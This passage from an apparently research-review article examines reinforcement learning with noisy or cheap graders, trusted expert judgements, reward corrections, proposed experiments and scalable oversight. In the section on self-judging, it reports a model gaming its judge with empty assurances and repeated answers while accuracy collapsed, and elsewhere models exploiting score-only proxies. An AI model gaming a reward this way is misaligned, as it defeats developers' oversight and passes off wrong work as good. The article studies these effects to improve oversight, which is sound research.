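This produced about 35% of the full gain on both tasks, with 50 times fewer expert gradings for stories and 30 times fewer for plans. For plans, however, the untaught proxy had done slightly better. New guides after the first brought little improvement. Most of the expert's gradings went into comparing guides and checking for over-fitting rather than teaching the proxy.

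Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's complete critiques worked much better. Here Ye and Benton did not wait for over-fitting. They collected new critiques and updated the proxy at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps:

| Task | Expert gradings before training | Expert gradings per update | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 80% |
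| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |

Achieving the full gain required a third as many expert gradings as direct training for stories, and a tenth as many for plans. The smallest budget for stories used up to 20 times fewer gradings than direct training. But even the smallest budgets required thousands of gradings, and with fewer, fine-tuning at first made the proxy agree less with the expert.

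### What the proxy needed from the expert

The written critiques mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on scores alone, with as much data as in the largest story run, the model began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. An expert therefore seems to provide much more information by explaining a verdict than by only giving a score, though a detailed critique would take a person longer to write.

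The critiques also had to cover recent outputs. Ye and Benton took proxies from different stages of a run and used each to train a fresh model. The proxy based only on the untrained model's stories could not produce the full gain, but the proxies from the next two updates could. A developer who collects all the expert critiques before training would miss mistakes that appear only later.

For the grading guides, Ye and Benton tried choosing outputs on which the proxy's scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, and neither method worked better than random choice. Selection helped in Wang, Lu and colleagues' experiments because each true answer replaced a wrong reward on a particular problem. For the guides, selection only affected which five or ten examples were included, and two guides written from the same examples often differed more than guides from different selection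 methods.

Ye and Benton's experiments cast doubt on the optimists' first premise, that a verifier only has to be right more often than not. The scores were not simply right or wrong, so Ye and Benton measured the correlation between the advantages the proxy gave and those the expert would have given. A positive correlation is roughly equivalent to a J above 0, but it did not guarantee improvement. In some later stages of training, the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was positive. The researchers suggest that a model can suddenly become incoherent or far too wordy, which outweighs many small improvements. They also needed about 1,000 expert gradings to measure the correlation reliably.

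Both tasks are hard to grade, but the models could already write stories and plans of some quality. The AI expert was also easier to copy than a panel of people might be. Its scores for the same story varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100, whereas Hwang and colleagues' human experts agreed on just 55% of comparisons between reports. The savings are approximate because each method was run only once or twice.

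### Measuring a cheap grader's mistakes

Trusted judgements can also measure a cheap grader's error rates, which the training program then uses to correct the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues did this for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. They took 20% of the problems in a dataset, replaced half of the right answers with wrong ones, and counted how often a reward model misjudged them. During training, they replaced each reward r with

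corrected reward = (r − a) / J

where a is the false positive rate.

On grade-school mathematics, one reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. With the correction, Llama's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other three combinations of language model and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points.

It is less clear that the correction removed the effect of noise. These runs used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean cancels the term a, and because the researchers used the same error rates for every problem, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, about 1.7 for this reward model. This gives the rewards more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is useful because noise weakens the rewards but not the penalty. However, a developer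 could get the same effect by changing a setting.

One of El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with simulated noise supports this reading. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Llama scored 59.8% without the correction and 71.0% with it, but only 65.7% with perfect rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also keeps the model from over-fitting. A simpler explanation is that the run with perfect rewards also gave the rewards too little weight.

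If so, experts need to estimate only one number, J, which might take a couple of hundred grades. The estimate could easily be too high, though, because an answer that someone has altered on purpose is probably easier to spot than a model's own mistake.

The correction did little on the harder task, programming, where the reward model approved 53% of wrong programs and its J was only about 0.24. With the correction, Qwen's accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama's from 8.6% to 8.7%. Knowing the error rates also doesn't help when the errors are systematic, as Zhu and Kang found with wrong answer keys. The trusted labels came from the datasets here too.

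### Showing a judge a few right answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, by Rentschler and Roberts (2026), uses the fewest trusted labels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and had the model judge its own solutions. They asked it whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on true answers.

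When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical one, or to repeat the answer many times, and the judge accepted both. Averaging the verdicts of four different judge models did not prevent this, because the model being trained found phrases that most of them accepted.

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the true answer on a random share of problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%, or about 75 of the 7,500 training problems.

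This result is remarkable because Egashira and colleagues could not prevent a collapse by using a perfect verifier at one step in ten. The reward's logarithmic form may explain it. Suppose the judge gives one solution to an unlabelled problem a 99% chance of being right and another 95%. The logarithms differ by only 0.04. On a labelled problem, where the judge can see the true answer, it might give a wrong solution a 0.1% chance and a right one 99%, a difference of 6.9. Rentschler and Roberts do not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the labelled problem would have about 170 times as much influence. Once the judge approves nearly everything else, a few labelled problems could decide the direction of training. Standard GRPO would remove this extra influence, and Rentschler and Roberts did not test whether their method still works without it.

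The experiment also didn't include a model trained on the labelled problems alone. The 75 answers might have been enough without a judge on mathematics this easy, since other Qwen models improved greatly after training on a single problem. The result shows that a few true answers can keep a cheap judge useful for longer, but not that the method would work on tasks the model mostly fails, or with experts who make mistakes.

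A cheap judge can also reward a quality that the true answers don't measure. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on reading questions with true answers and added a reward when the judge rated the answer as supported by the text. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test where the text contradicts common knowledge, but fell from 62.1% to 57.0% on the original kinds of question.

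### What a small budget buys

To compare these methods, suppose that every trusted judgement takes an expert 15 minutes:

| Use of trusted judgements | Number | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a judge 1% of the answers (Rentschler and Roberts) | 75 answers | 19 |
| Filtering unlabelled problems (Yang and colleagues) | 1,000 answers | 250 |
| Measuring error rates on 20% of GSM8K (El Mansouri and colleagues) | 1,500 answers | 375 |
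| Replacing chosen majority votes in mathematics (Wang, Lu and colleagues) | up to 7,000 answers | 1,750 |
| Teaching a proxy, 80% of the gain on stories (Ye and Benton) | 5,000–7,500 critiques | 1,250–1,900 |
| Teaching a proxy, all of the gain on stories (Ye and Benton) | 33,000–50,000 critiques | 8,300–12,500 |

The methods in the first four rows need few expert hours, partly because a program can reuse each answer to grade many attempts. Only the proxy method has worked on open-ended tasks, and it takes the most expert time. Its 1,900 hours are about one person's working year, while grading 100,000 outputs directly would take more than twelve years. That saving would matter to a large developer with access to a few specialists.

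With a small budget, the worst method was to use trusted judgements on a random subset of tasks and leave the cheap rewards on the rest unchanged. The better methods used the trusted judgements to improve the cheap grader or to decide which cheap rewards to discard. Training on the trusted judgements alone is also a useful comparison, because it is simple, needs no cheap grader, and beat the random mixture.

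On tasks with definite answers, the evidence favours spending experts' time on problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong. On open-ended tasks, it favours detailed critiques throughout the run, so that they cover new kinds of mistake. But no human expert supplied the trusted judgements in any of these experiments, and the logic puzzles and programming problems were the only tasks that the models mostly failed. On the puzzles, most of the improvement came from the true answers. On the programming problems, accuracy was only about 10% even with a corrected cheap grader.

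## Experiments that could settle the question

A developer deciding how much expert checking a hard task needs will find few experiments on similar tasks. Of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 46 train a model, and 44 of those use a Qwen model. The models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several central results depend on a single training run or on one pairing of a model with a judge. The survey found no training studies on verifiers for long tasks that an AI system carries out with tools.

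Gupta and Joshi propose a list of things that future studies should report. Several bear directly on this dispute:

- the verifier's false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training
- the score a perfect verifier would give, alongside the training reward
- the final checkpoint as well as the best one
- results from repeated runs and from more than one model family
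- comparison runs with random reward and format reward
- scores on test questions newer than the model

The list leaves out the number of expert judgements, which is what the two sides disagree about. A study should count all of them, including those that researchers use to tune the verifier or choose a checkpoint.

Four experiments would fill most of the gap, and the first needs no experts.

### Vary difficulty and noise together

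Researchers would use a program that generates problems of adjustable difficulty, such as the long decimal sums that Egashira and colleagues used. They would have the model attempt each problem 1,000 times, then sort the problems into sets with pass rates of about 50%, 10%, 1% and zero successes. (Zero successes in 1,000 attempts means the true pass rate is probably below 0.3%.) They would train a separate copy of the model for each combination of problem set and noise level, with 0%, 20%, 40% or 50% of the verdicts on single attempts flipped. Every run would get 100,000 verdicts, so a noisy run could not make up for wrong verdicts by using more data.

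Comparing a run on noisy verdicts with runs on fewer but correct ones would test the label-cost formula. The formula implies that 100,000 verdicts with 40% flipped are worth about 4,000 correct ones at a 50% pass rate, but only about 165 at a 1% pass rate, where 165 attempts would contain one or two right answers. If the noisy run at the 1% pass rate did much better than a run on 165 correct verdicts, noise tolerance would save more labels than the formula implies.

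The main measure would be the pass rate on new problems from the same set, scored by a perfect verifier. The experiments should also report pass@k, because noise can affect the two measures differently. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 40% of groups, pass@1 fell to 75.6%, while pass@16 matched clean training.

Pass rate is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so the experiment needs two controls. The first is a fixed limit on answer length. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising one model's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. The second is another model with the same starting scores. Two of Mao and colleagues' OLMo-2 checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but after training with true reward, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

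The set with no successes shows how much damage noise does by itself, because nearly all of its rewards would come from flipped verdicts. This set also needs an extra run that mixes in easier problems. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several training methods, including some that give partial credit, on a graph-search task that their model never solved. All of them failed, but adding easier examples to the training set worked. Partial credit did help Sun and colleagues' model get started on its factory problems, so the best remedy seems to depend on the task.

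The closest existing study is by Rahman and colleagues, who tested with up to 90% of the answer keys wrong but left out the hardest tasks. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, wrong keys lowered the model's scores most on the AIME questions. But the experiment varied the difficulty of the test questions but not of the training problems, so it can't show how noise affects learning from hard problems.

### Spend one expert budget in four ways

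The second experiment would give each method 250 expert hours, enough for 1,000 grades at 15 minutes each. Programming tasks would suit it. Experts would read each program and judge whether it works, while the researchers kept a thorough set of tests to themselves. A small language model would serve as the cheap judge. The four methods would be:

- Experts grade all eight attempts in 125 groups, and the model trains on nothing else.
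- Experts grade the same number of attempts, and the cheap judge grades the other 99,000.
- Experts grade the attempts on which the cheap judge is most likely to do damage, and the program discards its other doubtful verdicts.
- Experts write critiques throughout the run, and the researchers use them to retrain the cheap judge.

The experiment would measure the share of new tasks on which the model's programs pass the hidden tests. For comparison, one run would use the cheap judge alone, another would use the hidden tests as verifier, and a third would use random reward. The budget has to be in hours because a critique takes longer to write than a grade.

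The researchers would also have to specify how they choose which problems to send to experts. In Wang, Lu and colleagues' experiments, the obvious rule of picking the problems on which the model's answers disagree most did about as well as picking at random (31.5% against 32.2% on the 4B model), even though their own selection method worked well. The size of the budget matters too. Their method matched full labelling on the 1.7B model when it had true answers for 40% of the problems instead of 20%, so a comparison at a single budget could lead to the wrong conclusion about which method is better.

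Wang, Lu and colleagues' study is closest to this design, and Ye and Benton's covers the fourth method on open-ended tasks. Neither used human experts, who get tired and disagree with one another.

### Use tasks that are new to the model

The third experiment tests whether noisy rewards can teach a model something it doesn't already know. The tasks should have invented rules, like Sun and colleagues' factory language, or the model should have public training data that researchers can search. New questions alone are not enough, because a competition problem written last week may still need only familiar methods.

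OLMo-2 is a good choice because its developers publish both its data and its checkpoints. On invented arithmetic problems, correct verdicts account for about 75 points of the gain made by the checkpoint from the end of general training (79.5 points with true reward, 4.3 with random). Researchers could train this checkpoint with 10% to 50% of the verdicts flipped and see how quickly those 75 points disappear. A suitable measure is

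share kept = (noisy gain − control gain) / (true gain − control gain)

where the control gain is the larger of the gains from random reward and format reward. If a noisy run gained 60 points and random reward was the better control, the share kept would be 74%.

Mao and colleagues also wrote questions about made-up facts, which no training text could have contained. When trained with true reward, a much earlier checkpoint reached 97.5% on these questions but only 8.5% on the arithmetic. Testing each flip rate on both kinds of task would show whether noise matters more where the model is less prepared.

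Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a good example of the random-reward control. They trained a Qwen model of about 36 billion parameters that reasons in Greek, and registered their predictions before the reinforcement learning began. Rewards based on verdicts reduced the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards left it about the same. The improvement therefore depended on the verdicts, though writing a final line in the right format is hardly a new ability.

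### Use real expert mistakes

The fourth experiment tests whether experts' mistakes do more harm than random ones. Researchers would collect 500 hard questions whose answers they have verified at length. Specialists would then answer them without help and get some wrong. The researchers would train one copy of a model on the specialists' answers and another on the verified ones. A third copy would get verdicts based on the verified answers, with random errors added to match the false positive and false negative rates that the specialists' answers produce. If the first copy did worse than the third, the pattern of the mistakes would be to blame, since the error rates would be the same.

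This would take little of the specialists' time because a program can reuse each answer. Even at an hour per question, they would need only 500 hours. Zhu and Kang's experiment with database queries comes close to this design, since it compared training on real human errors with training on corrected examples. It lacks only a run with random errors at matching rates.

Open-ended work needs a different version of the experiment, in which experts grade outputs one at a time. The researchers would mix in outputs whose quality they know, without telling the graders which ones. These outputs should contain the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot than planted ones, and should come from both early and late in training.

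Having experts grade items whose correct answers are known but hidden from them can show whether they make the same mistakes, which can't be determined from their agreement alone. Suppose two specialists are each wrong on 39% of items. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 15% of items. If both are wrong on 25%, the correlation between their errors is about 0.4, and adding more specialists will help much less. Having both specialists grade about 120 items would usually be enough to tell these cases apart. At 15 minutes per grade, this would take a total of 60 hours.

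*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors in this way when experts reviewed an AI system's judgements of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgements, which gives a J of about 0.34. They also seldom acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI system was wrong and 17% where it was right. An experiment should therefore record both whether the expert noticed a problem and what grade would enter training.

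Seeing an AI judge's verdict first may also influence a grader. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who made judgments with access to an AI system they knew was usually but not always right, and concluded that it was difficult to give them useful help. Half of the graders should therefore work without seeing the AI judge's verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides a ready-made collection of flawed reasoning with the errors marked. But its examples are fixed, so it can't show whether a model in training would learn to produce the errors that graders miss.

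Even the researchers' own answers need checking. Zhang classified every false reward in the leaky-tests experiment by whether the program really had a bug. Under the first set of rules, 68.8% did, but after several rounds of corrections the figure fell to 47.6%.

### What each side should expect

The three positions make different predictions about these experiments. Their supporters have not committed themselves to numbers, so the table gives what their arguments imply:

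| Experiment | Optimists | Critics who credit elicitation | Critics who say it works only on partly solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and noise | Moderate noise slows learning but leaves most of the gain, even at a 1% pass rate | The model tolerates noise on familiar kinds of task, whatever the pass rate | Tolerance is high at a 50% pass rate, lower at 10% and almost gone at 1% |
| One budget, four methods | Adding a cheap judge beats expert grades alone and comes close to the hidden tests | On familiar tasks, even the cheap judge alone does well; on unfamiliar ones, no method comes close to the hidden tests | The cheap judge helps on tasks the model often solves and adds little on the rest |
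| New tasks | Noisy reward keeps most of the gain that depends on verdicts | Noisy reward does little better than random or format reward | The share kept depends on the starting pass rate, not on whether the task is new |
| Real expert mistakes | Real mistakes do about as much harm as random ones | Neither does much harm on familiar tasks; both do on new ones | The harm from either grows as right answers get rarer |

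The most informative test would combine the first and third experiments, using tasks that have invented rules and that the model solves about 1% of the time. If the model learned these tasks well with 20% of the verdicts flipped, but did not improve with random reward, both groups of critics would be wrong about these tasks. If it learned them from correct verdicts but not from noisy ones, the optimists would be wrong about the tasks that matter most to their argument.

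### How many runs it would take

Two training runs with identical settings can end with different scores, because the model samples its attempts at random. To detect a difference of d points between two methods, researchers need roughly

runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the scores from repeated runs. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, measured an s of about 5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes

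2 × 7.84 × 25 / 9 ≈ 44 runs

per method, or 88 in total. A 2-point difference takes about 99 runs per method.

A test whose scores vary less between runs can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) repeated the training of a 4-billion-parameter model three times. The standard deviation across runs was 5.1 points on AIME's 30 questions, 1.0 on a larger mathematics test and 0.2 on the average of all the tests. For a standard deviation of 1.0, the formula gives two runs per method, but three or four would be safer because the formula assumes that researchers already know s. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), repeated runs on programming tasks varied by about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model.

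*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) established a gain of 3.15 points with only three runs per method. It averaged scores over 14 benchmarks, which kept the standard deviation to about 0.3. It also used the same three random seeds for both methods, but this did not reduce the variation in the difference between their scores.

The formula assumes that scores cluster around their average, which isn't always true. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated a fine-tuning run with three different seeds, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. Noisy rewards can produce far worse failures. Gupta and Joshi describe 10 training runs with one judge, 5 of which collapsed. If a method makes one run in five collapse, there is a 33% chance that a study with five runs will have no collapses. Studies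 should report how many runs collapsed as well as the average score.

The optimists also need to show that noise makes little difference, and failing to find a significant difference is not enough. Plesner and colleagues found none at 15% noise, but they note that this does not establish that noisy and clean training are equivalent. Zhang's method is better. Before training, Zhang chose 1.5 points as the largest loss that would count as harmless, then tested whether the data ruled out a larger one. Five runs per method were enough to estimate the difference to within 0.8 points, and the conclusion was the same for two more model families.

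Repeated runs cost little when a computer does the grading, but in the second experiment experts have to grade new outputs from every run. Four methods at 250 hours each, with 44 runs per method, would take 44,000 expert hours. Four runs per method would take 4,000 hours, or about $124,000 at $31 an hour. It would be sensible to run all four methods with a simulated expert first, such as the hidden tests with errors added, and then use people only for the best two.

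### What the experiments could not show

All four experiments require researchers to know the right answers. The experiments could show how experts' mistakes affect training on database queries or programs, but not on research questions that no one can answer. Experts may also share fewer mistakes on tasks whose answers someone can verify. If so, even a complete set of results would underestimate how much experts' mistakes harm training on other tasks.

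Researchers could test extrapolation from easier to harder tasks on a smaller scale, using work that only specialists can check. General programmers would grade the work, and researchers would use results from easier tasks to predict the outcome of training on those grades. Specialists could then measure the prediction's error. An accurate prediction would give some confidence about extrapolating to somewhat harder tasks, but extrapolation to tasks beyond every specialist would remain untested.

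Partial knowledge can sometimes replace a full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the fact that a specialist who can't answer a question spanning several fields may still be able to rule out one option. Suppose each question has four options and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that gets 30% of the questions wrong will then choose the ruled-out option about 10% of the time, so researchers can work out from that 10% that its accuracy is 70%, without knowing any of the right answers. The paper tested its approach on existing benchmarks, where the right answers were available for comparison. On a question that nobody can answer, the estimate would depend on the specialists ruling out options correctly. If they all shared a misconception, the estimate would be wrong, and researchers couldn't tell from the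 data.
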